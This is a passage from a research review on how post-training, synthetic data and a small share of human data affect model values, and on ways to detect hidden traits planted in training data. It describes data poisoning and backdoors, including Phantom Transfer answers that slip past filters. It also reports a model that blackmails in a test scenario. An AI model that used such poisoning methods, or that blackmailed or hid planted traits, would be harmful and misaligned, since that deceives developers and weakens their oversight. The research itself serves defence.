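log[P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)] − log[P(rejected) / P₀(rejected)]

P is the probability the model assigns to an answer now, and P₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage. If both answers support immigration, making supportive answers more likely raises both terms and leaves the difference about the same, so training barely rewards a change in stance.

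To check this, the researchers generated two answers with opposite stances for each of 9,453 prompts and always marked the supportive one as preferred. Direct preference optimization then raised the model's support for immigration by 53 points. When they marked the opposing answer as preferred, the model moved only part of the way toward opposition. Proximal policy optimization, another common algorithm, hardly changed the stance in either case, because it penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. With a weaker penalty, the stance moved more. So the second stage can change values, but only if its data contrasts them and the algorithm lets the model move far enough from its starting point.

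Something similar seems to hold in a commercial system. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only the supervised fine-tuning stage. These models scored much like the finished products on tests of unsafe answers, ethical dilemmas and cheating on tasks, so the later stages, including reinforcement learning, had changed these results little. Google DeepMind cautions that this may not apply to other model families or future versions of Gemini.

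### Why some effects last

Training on a hundred Alpaca examples can remove a model's refusals, but political stances mostly survive a full stage of preference optimization. Backdoors can also survive post-training, as can some of the good behavior that models learn from pretraining documents about AI. There are three main possible explanations for why some effects last and others don't.

The first is whether the later training rewards or penalizes the same behavior. This explains the stances well, because the preference data rarely compared one stance with another. It may also explain a result in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026). Plaut trained four open models to avoid harmful mistakes while using tools, such as deleting important files when a user asks for more disk space. Plaut then trained them to be as helpful as possible on the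 same kinds of task, and 84% of the safety gain survived. Helpfulness and safety scores were almost unrelated in the training data, so rewarding helpfulness didn't systematically reward unsafe behavior. Plaut suggests that the safe strategies may also have been close to the most helpful strategies nearby. The training method probably helped too, since it penalized the models for moving away from their safety-trained versions.

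Ordinary instruction data can weaken refusals even though it contains no harmful requests. Every example in it shows the assistant doing what the user asked, and refusing is an exception to that habit. The apology experiment suggests that whether a model refuses depends heavily on the first few words of its answer, which every training example affects. Two datasets can therefore overlap in the behavior they teach without sharing a subject. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, also treat the similarity of the data and the overlap of contexts as central to how much safety a model loses.

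The second candidate is agreement with pretraining, which elasticity supports. It could explain why documents about well-behaved AI, added during pretraining, had a more lasting effect than Brazilek and Tidmarsh's animal welfare documents, which were used to train a finished chat model, though the amounts of text also differed greatly. Other results count against this explanation. Plaut's models had a strong tendency to act before asking, and the effect of the training that overcame it mostly lasted. The neutrality that models learned from WildChat also lasted, though it differed greatly from the base model's behavior.

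Pretraining may affect how secure a fine-tuned behavior is, even when models appear to have learned it equally well. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compared models that received their pretraining data on different schedules. After the same fine-tuning, they all wrote well-behaved text, but when the researchers probed them directly, some gave misaligned completions a higher probability than others did.

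The third possible explanation is that a trigger protects the behavior, as with backdoors and with misalignment that appears only in prompts resembling the bad data. This looks like a special case of the first explanation, since the trigger keeps later data from affecting the behavior. But the protection is imperfect. Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor faded even with further training on clean text.

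Overlap with later data is the explanation that fits the most cases, provided that overlap includes general habits of answering as well as subject matter. How strongly the later training changes the parameters also matters, as the LoRA results show. This ranking of explanations is tentative because none of these experiments varied overlap, agreement with pretraining and the presence of a trigger separately.

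If it is right, later training can change values more easily than backdoors, because almost any dataset can strengthen or weaken values. A developer could probably restore much of what each round of training suppressed by retraining on the same small collection of human data afterward, given how few examples it took to bring back refusals. Bad behavior returns just as easily. Huang and colleagues retrained misaligned models on good advice until they behaved normally, but a few steps of training on bad advice made them misaligned again.

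## Can a small human share hold its own when AI writes the rest?

A developer could keep human data in the training mix throughout, rather than retrain on a small human collection after each round to repair the model. Research on how much of the mix people would have to write measures accuracy and text quality, so it applies to values only by analogy. On a familiar task, a few human examples can help much more than their share of the data would suggest. Over many generations of models, a small human share can limit random errors fairly well, but it is much less effective against a consistent bias in one direction.

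### What the last 10% is worth

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, gradually replaced human training examples with AI-written ones and measured the effect on accuracy. They used four datasets for checking whether a text supports a claim and four for answering questions about a text, on subjects from science and news to children's stories. For each human example, they gave GPT-3.5-Turbo its source text and three human examples to imitate, and the model wrote a new claim or a new question with its answer. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mixtures of a fixed size and tested it on human-written examples from each dataset.

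On almost every dataset, replacing up to 90% of the human examples did little harm, but replacing the last 10% sharply reduced performance. When Ashok and May looked more closely at that range, using 5,000 examples in total, models trained with 125 human examples (2.5%) reliably beat models trained with none. The table gives question-answering scores in BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. The last two columns are averages of three runs.

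| Dataset | All human | 10% human | No human | 125 human in 5,000 | No human in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (reading passages) | 47.9 | 44.5 | 18.2 | 38.4 | 19.1 |
| FairyTaleQA (children's stories) | 39.3 | 38.1 | 30.1 | 36.9 | 28.4 |
| QAConv (emails and discussions) | 35.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 37.4 | 35.2 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new case) | 67.0 | 71.0 | 62.1 | 69.5 | 59.6 |

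Doubling the human examples from 125 to 250 raised the average score on only one of these four datasets. The model seems to have learned quickly from the first 125, and on CoQA it may have learned mostly how long an answer should be. GPT-3.5's answers tended to be longer than human ones. With no human examples left, exact matches on CoQA fell from 36.2% to 13.6%, but a looser measure, which only checks whether one answer contains the other, stayed at 58.2%. The model apparently still gave the right words but added extra ones. On ROPES the looser measures also fell, by 8 to 11 points, so the human examples there improved more than style.

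A small share of human data also lost its outsized effect when Ashok and May trained on two fact-checking datasets and tested on a third. Accuracy on FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia, declined steadily from 83.0% with only human data to 78.9% with 75% synthetic data and 76.0% with only synthetic data. Human examples were still better than synthetic ones, but the benefit was roughly proportional to their share. This is discouraging for anchoring values, because values have to carry over to new situations.

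### How many synthetic examples is a human one worth?

Ashok and May also estimated an exchange rate between human and synthetic data. They trained models on purely synthetic sets of different sizes and fitted the scores with the curve

score = a₀ + a₁ · log(number of synthetic examples)

They then added 200 human examples to a synthetic set, measured the new score, and used the curve to estimate how many extra synthetic examples would have produced the same score. On WANLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, they estimated about 17,000, or roughly 85 for each human example. The estimates for the other datasets varied very widely.

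| Dataset | Mean | Median | Middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI | 17,671 | 16,905 | 9,711 to 22,931 |
| ROPES | 17,333 | 6,006 | 3,623 to 21,944 |
| FairyTaleQA | 281,951 | 36,901 | 15,129 to 813,135 |
| FEVER | 1,155 | 237 | −1,400 to 7,073 |

The logarithm explains much of this spread. Suppose each tenfold increase in synthetic data adds three points. Matching a three-point gain from human data then takes ten times as much synthetic data, and matching a six-point gain takes a hundred times as much, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in the estimate. The negative numbers for FEVER arise because the model had almost stopped improving with any kind of data. Ashok and May interpret the enormous FairyTaleQA figures as a sign that human data may sometimes allow performance that synthetic data alone can't reach, rather than as literal estimates.

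This experiment did not cleanly separate human from synthetic data. Even the fully synthetic sets relied on human source texts and imitated human examples. Some of the "human" data also involved AI, since GPT-3 drafted examples for WANLI that crowd workers then revised and labeled. The human-written tests also favored human training data, though that would be a smaller flaw in a study of values, where the aim is agreement with people.

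GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, which probably write better examples. Ashok and May found the same pattern when GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples, and with fine-tuned models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, though these models also date from 2024 or earlier. The pattern also appeared in Arabic, Georgian and Indonesian, although the sharp drop began at a different share in each language. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) found that synthetic data was almost as useful as the original data on general language tests but less useful on a harder test aimed at a known weakness. If that holds more widely, a developer who checks only average scores could miss what the human data contributed.

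Cutting back on human examples may be especially unwise for moral questions. Ashok and May cite a 2023 study of text classification in which synthetic data was less useful for more subjective tasks. They also cite work showing that GPT-3.5 often disagreed with people on important ethical questions.

### Many generations of models

Ashok and May studied a single generation. If each model writes training data for the next, small errors can build up. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse, but they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any rise in error to the disappearance of rare kinds of data. These differences help explain why some results seem to require a large human share and others almost none.

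One of the stricter conditions comes from Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*. They considered a model that developers repeatedly retrain on a fixed set of real data plus its own latest output. If λ is the amount of synthetic data divided by the amount of real data, they proved that the process is stable when

λ · (1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

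Here ε is the distance between the real data and the best model of the chosen type, while L and α describe the shape of the training objective near that model. If the best model is nearly perfect, ε is close to zero and λ has to be below one half, which means real data must make up more than two thirds of the total. Within that range, retraining moves a slightly wrong model back toward the best one. With four real examples for every synthetic one, each round cuts the remaining error to a third or less.

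This condition guarantees stability, but a model can be stable without meeting it. In Bertrand and colleagues' image tests, one model trained on small photographs stayed stable even with equal amounts of real and synthetic data. The proof also assumes that each model starts training from its predecessor's parameters, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading labs don't train their models that way.

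Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached what sounds like a much harsher conclusion, that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. Their theory concerns linear regression, a simple statistical method, and gives the error on real data as roughly

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

The first term depends on the noise in the data (σ²), the number of quantities to learn (d) and the number of examples (n), and it shrinks as the dataset grows. In the second term, p is the synthetic share and c² measures how far the synthetic data is from the real data. This term stays the same however much data a developer adds, and the paper defines collapse as this error floor. The floor is only 0.0001c² with 1% synthetic data, but it is 0.98c² with 1% human data and 0.81c² with 10%, so a small human share removes very little of the error.

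The outlook improves if each model's output replaces the synthetic data in the next mix while the human share stays fixed. The original mismatch then fades, and the error settles at

baseline error / (1 − p²)

where the baseline is the first term of the previous formula. That comes to about 50 times the baseline with 1% human data and about 5 times with 10%. The baseline can be tiny in a large dataset, so even 50 times as much may be tolerable. But the original mismatch fades slowly when the human share is small. After ten rounds, about 82% of it remains with 1% human data, compared with 12% when the human share is 10%. If the human share shrinks toward zero, the error keeps growing with each round.

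### Keeping the old data

Developers can keep earlier data when they add more. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues pretrained sequences of small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on simple children's stories. After each round, the latest model wrote a new set of stories as large as the original. The next model's error rose when the new set replaced the previous one, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added it to all the earlier sets.

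The original stories made up a shrinking share of the accumulated data, falling to 10% once there were ten equal batches. At a hundred batches the share would be 1%. Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain with a linear model why this can still work. The random error from the i-th round enters a dataset with i batches, so its effect on the squared error shrinks to about 1/i². The total is therefore at most

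baseline error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = baseline error × π²/6

or about 1.64 times the baseline, however many rounds follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this result to a wider family of statistical models. The early synthetic batches help too, because they came from models that had not yet moved far from the original data.

More data alone doesn't explain the improvement. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the dataset grow in the same way but filled it entirely with new synthetic stories, the models still got worse, though more slowly. Keeping old data didn't fully solve the problem. An image generator trained on accumulated pictures of faces preserved broad features but stopped producing details such as glasses.

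These language experiments test whether keeping a share of the original data preserves its characteristics, whoever wrote it, which an anchor also has to do. They don't show that human writing has any special power to prevent collapse, because AI models wrote the original stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories that Gerstgrasser and colleagues used, and Dohmatob and colleagues tested their theory on similar stories by another AI model, Mixtral.

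Schaeffer and colleagues expect accumulation to prevent a catastrophic loss of quality, but they also expect some rare kinds of data to disappear. For moral views, the equivalent would be a model that keeps the majority view on a question and loses the minority ones. In a simple case they analyze, each model fits a bell curve to samples from the previous one. The curve narrows with every generation, which corresponds to the loss of variety. Its center also drifts farther from where it started, and this drift causes the growing error. Values could drift in a similar way while the text remained fluent and accurate.

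### A calculation of drift

Most of these theories deal with random errors, which partly cancel. For example, *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proves that training only on synthetic data always ends in collapse, but it assumes that no model adds bias. Bias in one direction should be worse, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that biased estimation speeds up collapse.

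A toy calculation shows what a human share could do about such a bias. Let d be the distance between a model's values and those in the human data, on some test. Suppose each model's output adds a further bias b, always in the same direction. The synthetic text then expresses values at a distance of d + b, and the human text is at zero. If the next model learns the average of the two, weighted by their shares, its distance is

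d′ = (1 − s)(d + b)

where s is the human share. Starting from zero, the drift after n generations is

dₙ = b · (1 − s)/s · [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ]

As n grows, the last factor approaches 1 and the drift levels off at (1 − s)b/s. At that level, the human data reduces each new model's drift by as much as the synthetic data increases it.

| Human share | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | Final level |
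|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10b | 100b | none |
| 1% | 9.5b | 63b | 99b |
| 10% | 5.9b | 9b | 9b |
| 50% | 1b | 1b | 1b |

Suppose the test measures how often a model recommends lying, and each generation's output adds one percentage point to that rate. After ten generations with no human data, the model would recommend lying 10 points more often than the human texts do. A 1% human share reduces that gap to 9.5 points, which is barely an improvement, while a 10% share reduces it to 5.9. The final level of 99 points in the 1% case shouldn't be taken literally, because a linear model makes little sense near the end of a scale.

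Random errors look much milder than a steady bias. With 1% human data, Dohmatob and colleagues' formula gives a squared error about 50 times the baseline, or a distance about 7 times the typical error in a single round. A steady bias grows to 99 times what each round adds. Evidence that a small human share prevents model collapse therefore doesn't show that it would stop a steady bias.

Keeping all the old data helps with bias too, but it doesn't set a limit. If every generation adds one batch as large as the original human collection, the drift after n further generations is

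b · (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1))

That is about 2b after ten generations and 4.2b after a hundred. Its growth slows but never stops, whereas random error stays below a fixed limit under the same conditions.

### When influence differs from share

The calculation assumes that a source's influence is proportional to its share of the data. Several experiments contradict this. In some, about the same number of documents was enough to plant a backdoor in corpora of very different sizes. In Ashok and May's question-answering tests, 2.5% human data also had far more than 2.5% of the effect.

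If a 1% human share had the influence of 10%, the calculation would use 0.1 for s. The drift after ten generations would be 5.9b instead of 9.5b, and it would level off at 9b instead of 99b. This is the optimistic case for a small anchor, and most of the benefit would come after many generations.

Developers could try to create that extra influence by giving human examples more weight in training. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, calculated the best weight when each round combines fresh real data with the previous model's output. If k is the amount of real data divided by the amount of synthetic data, the best weight for the real data is

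w = (√(k² + 4k) − k) / 2

When there is as much human data as AI-written data, the best weight for the human data, w, is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. A 1% human share should get a weight of about 9.6%, close to the tenfold boost in the optimistic case, and a 10% share should get about 28%. In the paper's simplest model, if 1% of examples are human, weighting all examples equally leaves about five times as much squared error as using the best weight.

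He and colleagues chose these weights to reduce random noise, so other weights might resist a bias better. A steady bias in the synthetic data would be a reason to give human text even more weight. The method also requires developers to know which texts people wrote, and this is already hard to determine in corpora like the K2 Team's.

Unequal influence could also work against the human data. Suppose a few slanted AI-written documents have ten times the effect their share suggests, so that each generation adds a bias of 10b. Even if the human 1% also has ten times its normal influence, the drift reaches about 59b after ten generations and levels off at 90b. That level is slightly lower than in the original 1% case, but the drift approaches it much faster.

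The human collection's influence probably also varies by subject. If the collection never covers a subject, it contributes none of the relevant text, so the model's values on that subject could drift by the full 10b in ten generations while staying closer to the human data on other subjects.

The bias may not stay constant either. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that synthetic data can omit less common perspectives and exaggerate the social biases of the model that wrote it, with each round compounding the last. To represent this, suppose that each model's output exaggerates the existing drift by a fraction g before adding b:

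d′ = (1 − s)[(1 + g)d + b]

The drift levels off only if g is less than s/(1 − s). A 1% human share can therefore contain exaggeration of up to about 1% per generation, and a 10% share can contain up to about 11%. Beyond those limits, the drift grows faster each generation unless something outside the formula stops it. Even a slight tendency to exaggerate could overwhelm a very small human share.

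### Direct evidence on values

A brief search found no experiment that varies the human share of the training data and measures the effect on a model's values. Experiments have shown that AI-written documents making up about 1% of the data can change a model's choices in moral dilemmas, but they didn't test whether a small human share keeps its influence when AI writes the rest.

The studies closest to this question measure demographic bias. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) examines gender bias in language models trained on short biographies of people in 28 professions. The researchers compared training on 27,752 human-written biographies, selected to balance the professions, with repeated training on synthetic ones. In one version, each generation starts with a fresh base model. In another, the same model keeps training on its own output. The paper reports that bias was amplified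 in models trained on synthetic data. Because it compares human-written with model-generated training data, it doesn't establish how much a 1% or 10% human share would help. Gender bias is also only one part of a model's values.

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) varies the share of real data, but it uses medical images. With no real images, the age distribution of the generated patients was off by 10.3 years. With 25% real images the error was slightly larger, at 10.5 years, and it fell to 8.6 years with 50% and 7.6 years with 75%. The balance of men and women came closest to the original with 50%. In question answering, by contrast, 2.5% human data brought large gains. The tasks are so different that neither result is a safe guide to values.

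A direct test would need people and AI models to answer the same moral questions differently, so that researchers could tell the two influences apart. Researchers would have to vary the share and the number of human answers separately and follow several generations of models. They would also have to test each model after full post-training, on questions that neither source had covered. Following five human shares for ten generations would take 50 models and cost about $1.75 million, at the $35,000 per model that Tice and colleagues spent.

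## Can developers find the small share that is steering a model?

A 1% human share would barely slow a steady bias in AI-written text, so developers would do better to find and remove the text that causes the bias. They can filter documents by content, trace a behavior to the training examples that caused it, or compare the model's internals before and after training. Each method has worked in some small fine-tuning experiments, but each gets much harder when no single document shows the unwanted trait.

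### Filtering what a reader can see

To filter a dataset, developers check every document with a keyword list, a small classifier or another language model, and drop whatever it flags. This takes little enough compute to use in pretraining, where Tice and colleagues used it to remove discussion of AI. The effects of filtering can also last longer than those of later correction. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* that hostile fine-tuning can easily bring back a behavior that safety training only suppressed, whereas filtering removes the behavior's source.

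But developers can find the documents steering a model only if they know what to look for and the documents show it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested a case where the documents don't show it. The researchers told a teacher model to favor Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and had it write brief answers to the 52,000 everyday requests in Alpaca. They then dropped every answer that referred to the favored subject or in which an AI judge detected any sympathy for it. The remaining answers, such as one naming who wrote *Jane Eyre*, looked like training data for brevity. Student models fine-tuned on them still often named the subject when asked for their favorite leader, religion or country, while students trained on clean answers almost never did.

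Unlike most subliminal learning, this effect passed between unrelated models, from Google's Gemma to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Using an unrelated model to write training data is therefore less of a safeguard than it seemed.

The team tried 11 defenses. Its keyword and AI-judge filters flagged at most 6% of the poisoned answers, about the same share as in clean data, although the AI judge had caught every example in several older attacks. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the subject after four treatments of the data. The control was removing 10% of the answers at random.

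| Subject | Random removal | Judge told how the attack works | Every answer paraphrased | Classifier trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

Paraphrasing cut the Reagan figure by more than two thirds here, though only from 80% to 60% in the full-size GPT-4.1. Draganov and colleagues call the improvement from both the judge and paraphrasing marginal, which understates the effect of paraphrasing. The rise for the United Kingdom may be noise, since each figure is based on 50 questions. The classifier stopped only one of the four attacks, even though it had already seen poisoned answers for these same four subjects, an advantage no real defender would have.

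The model's fondness for Catholicism depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than their count. A set with 2,000 poisoned answers and 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000. Souly and colleagues found that for backdoors the count matters instead. The results probably differ because a general fondness has no trigger to protect it from the influence of clean answers. If unwanted values behave the same way, good text can at least dilute them.

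### Deleting answers or replacing them

In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) studied existing habits of open models, rather than planted ones, and tested whether a student from another model family would inherit them from ordinary answers. One teacher, a Gemma model, tends to express distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. Conmy fine-tuned a Qwen base model on the Gemma model's answers to 20,000 requests, after an AI judge had removed any answers that showed even slight negative emotion. The student still expressed more distress than one trained on a Llama model's answers, although most of it was mild. Combining several rounds of judging raised the number of deleted answers from 1,011 to 1,988 but lowered the average distress score only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a ten-point scale.

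In another experiment, on honesty, the teacher was a Qwen model that denied documented facts about subjects sensitive to the Chinese government about 44% of the time. A filter found only four answers on such subjects among the 20,000. After training on the rest, a Llama student denied about 35% of the facts, up from 1%. When Conmy added 660 requests about China with honest answers from another model, the rate fell to around 5%. Adding the same requests with the Qwen model's answers instead raised it to 48%.

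Those 660 requests made up about 3% of the training set, and they largely overrode what the model had learned about China from the rest. This is some of the best evidence that a small share can protect a value, but it is limited because an AI model wrote the honest answers and the test covered the same subject as those answers.

Replacing answers also worked better than deleting them in other cases. One model nearly always blackmails in a test scenario, and a student trained on its answers did so 26% of the time. Deleting the 4% of requests that involved roleplay made no difference, but when Conmy kept those requests and took their answers from a model that rarely blackmails, the rate fell to 8.7%. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) reports the same pattern in Gemini for blackmail and for doubting that the year is 2026. In both Gemini cases, the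 requests that mattered were 5% to 7% of the training set.

A plausible explanation is that after deletion, the model still has to behave somehow in a roleplay, so it extends the habits it learned from the teacher's other answers. A replacement answer shows it a different way to behave in that situation.

Replacement requires knowing which requests matter, which can be hard to guess. Roleplay was not an obvious place to look for the cause of blackmail, and Conmy suspects that finding such links may take human judgment. The data may also contain no answers that break a rule. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, trained student models on the answers of a model that makes excuses for the choices it prefers. The students picked up the habit even from dilemmas in which either choice was allowed, so a filter for rule-breaking answers would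 have removed nothing.

Students don't always inherit a teacher's behavior. Conmy's blackmail result didn't appear in two smaller students, though at least one was probably too weak to handle the scenario. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) found no added censorship in American models trained on a heavily censored DeepSeek model's financial reasoning. The researchers' company, CTGT, released one of the models, so it has an interest in the result. A teacher's political leanings may also show up less often in answers to financial problems than in answers to 20,000 varied requests.

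### Tracing a behavior to its examples

Training data attribution tries to find the responsible examples without judging their content. Its main tool is the influence function, which estimates how much a training example z contributed to a behavior, represented by a sample answer q:

influence(z, q) ≈ g(z)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(q)

Here g is the gradient, the list of changes to the parameters that would most quickly alter the model's error on an example. If the gradients of z and q point the same way, training on z also makes q more likely. Suppose a model has two parameters and the behavior's gradient is (2, 0). A training example with gradient (3, 1) scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6. One with gradient (0, 5) scores zero, although training on it changes the model more.

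This small example leaves out H, which measures how sharply the error curves in each direction. Its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the parameters can change with little effect on the error. For a model with a billion parameters, H would have a billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The simplest methods drop it and measure only the angle between the gradients.

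Weckbecker and colleagues tested several gradient methods for ranking training data in subliminal learning, using number lists from teacher models that favored an animal. They trained student models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using three animals for each size. The best gradient method, EK-FAC, approximates the Hessian, H, instead of ignoring it. Training the 3-billion-parameter model on only the 30% of lists that EK-FAC ranked highest taught it the full preference for dogs. The ranking was much less useful for elephants, and in the largest model it barely worked except for dogs.

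Ranking individual tokens worked better than ranking whole lists, probably because the signal is in a few tokens scattered across many lists. Another method, which finds the tokens on which teachers with different favorite animals would disagree, usually worked even better. But it needs several such teachers, which a developer facing an unknown bias wouldn't have. EK-FAC needs less, but someone still has to supply sample answers that show the behavior.

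Attribution has also worked on emergent misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* found that training on examples with higher influence scores produced more misaligned models than training on lower-scoring ones. The researchers couldn't explain what made the worst examples so influential. Choosing examples by how wrong and assertive they were worked less well than choosing them by influence score, and the highest-scoring examples differed between models. *Concept Influence* (2026) also ranks training examples by their contribution to a model's misalignment, and checks the ranking by retraining without some of them.

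Google DeepMind argues that attribution works better for some causes than others. Attribution usually estimates how a model would change if a developer removed a few training examples. If any large batch of a teacher model's answers is enough to pass on a trait, removing a few changes nothing, so each example looks harmless even though together they cause the trait.

### GhostBusters

*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) tests a method, GradDiff, for identifying a planted trait when nobody knows which trait to look for. The paper reports that GradDiff succeeds on the Phantom Transfer data.

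The available figures come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written satirical summary, so they are less certain than the other results here. For each subject, the researchers reportedly paired 4,000 poisoned answers with clean answers to the same requests. GradDiff reportedly found a related theme for all four subjects: devotional language for Catholicism, US politics for Reagan, Soviet history for Stalin, and British spelling for the United Kingdom. A similar method based on activations found themes that were less clearly related.

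A reader can notice British spelling. Conmy had already questioned whether the Phantom Transfer filters were missing ordinary associations, such as London with rain. If they were, a person could notice at least part of the signal across thousands of answers, though no single answer would look suspicious. That would make the problem easier than in subliminal learning, where the signal is a slight skew in numbers.

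Once the researchers knew the trait, they could also weaken it. They replaced the 1% of poisoned answers that their method ranked highest (about 40 of the 4,000) with clean ones, which cut the rate at which the student named the subject from 63% to 31%. Replacing answers picked by an AI judge lowered the rate to 54%, and replacing random ones lowered it to 61%. In the reverse test, they added poisoned answers to a clean set until half the set was poisoned. Randomly chosen answers had no effect, but answers chosen by the method produced a rate of 66%.

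These methods have serious limits. Barlark reports that they were slow and expensive, that the researchers consider Phantom Transfer an unrealistically easy test, and that their first attempts in more realistic settings failed. A developer with a suspicious dataset also usually won't have a clean counterpart for every answer.

### Comparing a model before and after training

A developer can start by looking for what changed in the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* shows that fine-tuning on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations enough for simple tools to reveal the subject. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons instead, which requires no labeled examples or extra network such as a sparse autoencoder. Their comparisons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors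 in models with backdoors, emergent misalignment and traits from subliminal learning.

Internal changes can also appear before bad behavior does. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature, for example, became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, before the model behaved badly. Such a warning would help developers detect a slow drift in values. But these methods need a version of the model from before the unwanted training. If the data was mixed into pretraining from the start, the only earlier version is an untrained model with random weights, so developers would have to compare checkpoints saved during training or train a second model without the suspect source.

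Testing behavior alone is less reliable. Draganov and colleagues asked one of their pro-Reagan models directly what it liked, and an AI judge flagged something odd every time, compared with 30% of the time for a clean model. An automated auditing tool barely distinguished the two models. Direct questions also worked much less well when the researchers made the preference appear only with a trigger.

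Finding a trait doesn't guarantee that developers can remove it from a finished model. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for removing dangerous knowledge from a model seemed only to hide it. Retraining without the data that caused the trait is safer, but only if developers know which data that was.

### Records that the model doesn't see

Draganov and colleagues recommend combining audits with records of where data came from. Labeling text as human or AI isn't enough for pages that an AI model reworded, like some in the K2 corpus, because the original writer and the model could both have shaped the values in them. A useful record would name the original source, every model that wrote or reworded the text, and the prompt that produced each answer. Developers could then repeat the replacement experiments by swapping one model's answers for another's and seeing what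 changed.

The record should also cover models that influenced the training without writing any of the text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own text and a teacher scores it, so a label naming only the text's author would leave out the teacher. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, 2026) found that misalignment passes to the student more strongly this way than through ordinary fine-tuning.

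Labels are risky if the model can read them, because a tag on AI-written text could trigger whatever traits that text carries. Developers can avoid the most obvious version of this problem by storing the labels in a separate file, linked to each document by a number that never enters the training text.

Vocabulary and layout can reveal where training data came from even when its label is hidden. Developers could standardize both before training, but that would erase clues that auditors need. For example, converting all spelling to American would remove the pattern that led GradDiff to the United Kingdom. It would be better to keep the original alongside the cleaned version. There is also little reason to expect cleaning to remove the trait. When Conmy deleted every answer that mentioned Gemma or its makers, the student model stopped identifying itself as Gemma but showed just as much distress.

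The records should also list the datasets the developer mixed together, because Clarke and colleagues found that data can be harmless alone but create a backdoor when mixed with other data.

### What about a full pretraining corpus?

Filters for a known subject already work at pretraining scale, at least in research models. The studies that trace hidden traits to training data use fine-tuning sets of at most tens of thousands of examples, and often every example comes from the biased teacher model. None of these studies tries to find a hidden trait in a full pretraining corpus.

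One obstacle is the amount of computation required. Computing a document's gradient takes about as much computation as training on it once, so scoring all 22 trillion tokens of the K2 corpus would take roughly as much as pretraining the model again. A developer could score the documents with a smaller model instead, but the most influential examples of bad advice differed from model to model, so the smaller model might identify the wrong documents.

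False alarms are another problem. Two filters that Draganov and colleagues ran on clean data flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of it. At a thousand tokens per document, the K2 corpus would have 22 billion documents, and at those rates the filters would flag between 0.8 and 1.7 billion of them. A developer could do without that many documents, but could not have people read them all to find 250 poisoned ones.

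No study has measured the share at which these methods stop working. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in their largest model with 250 documents. Wang and colleagues' internal warning sign appeared at a share of training data about 30,000 times larger. Researchers could start to find where the methods fail by planting a known trait at smaller and smaller shares during pretraining, then giving the model and its corpus to auditors who don't know what the trait is.
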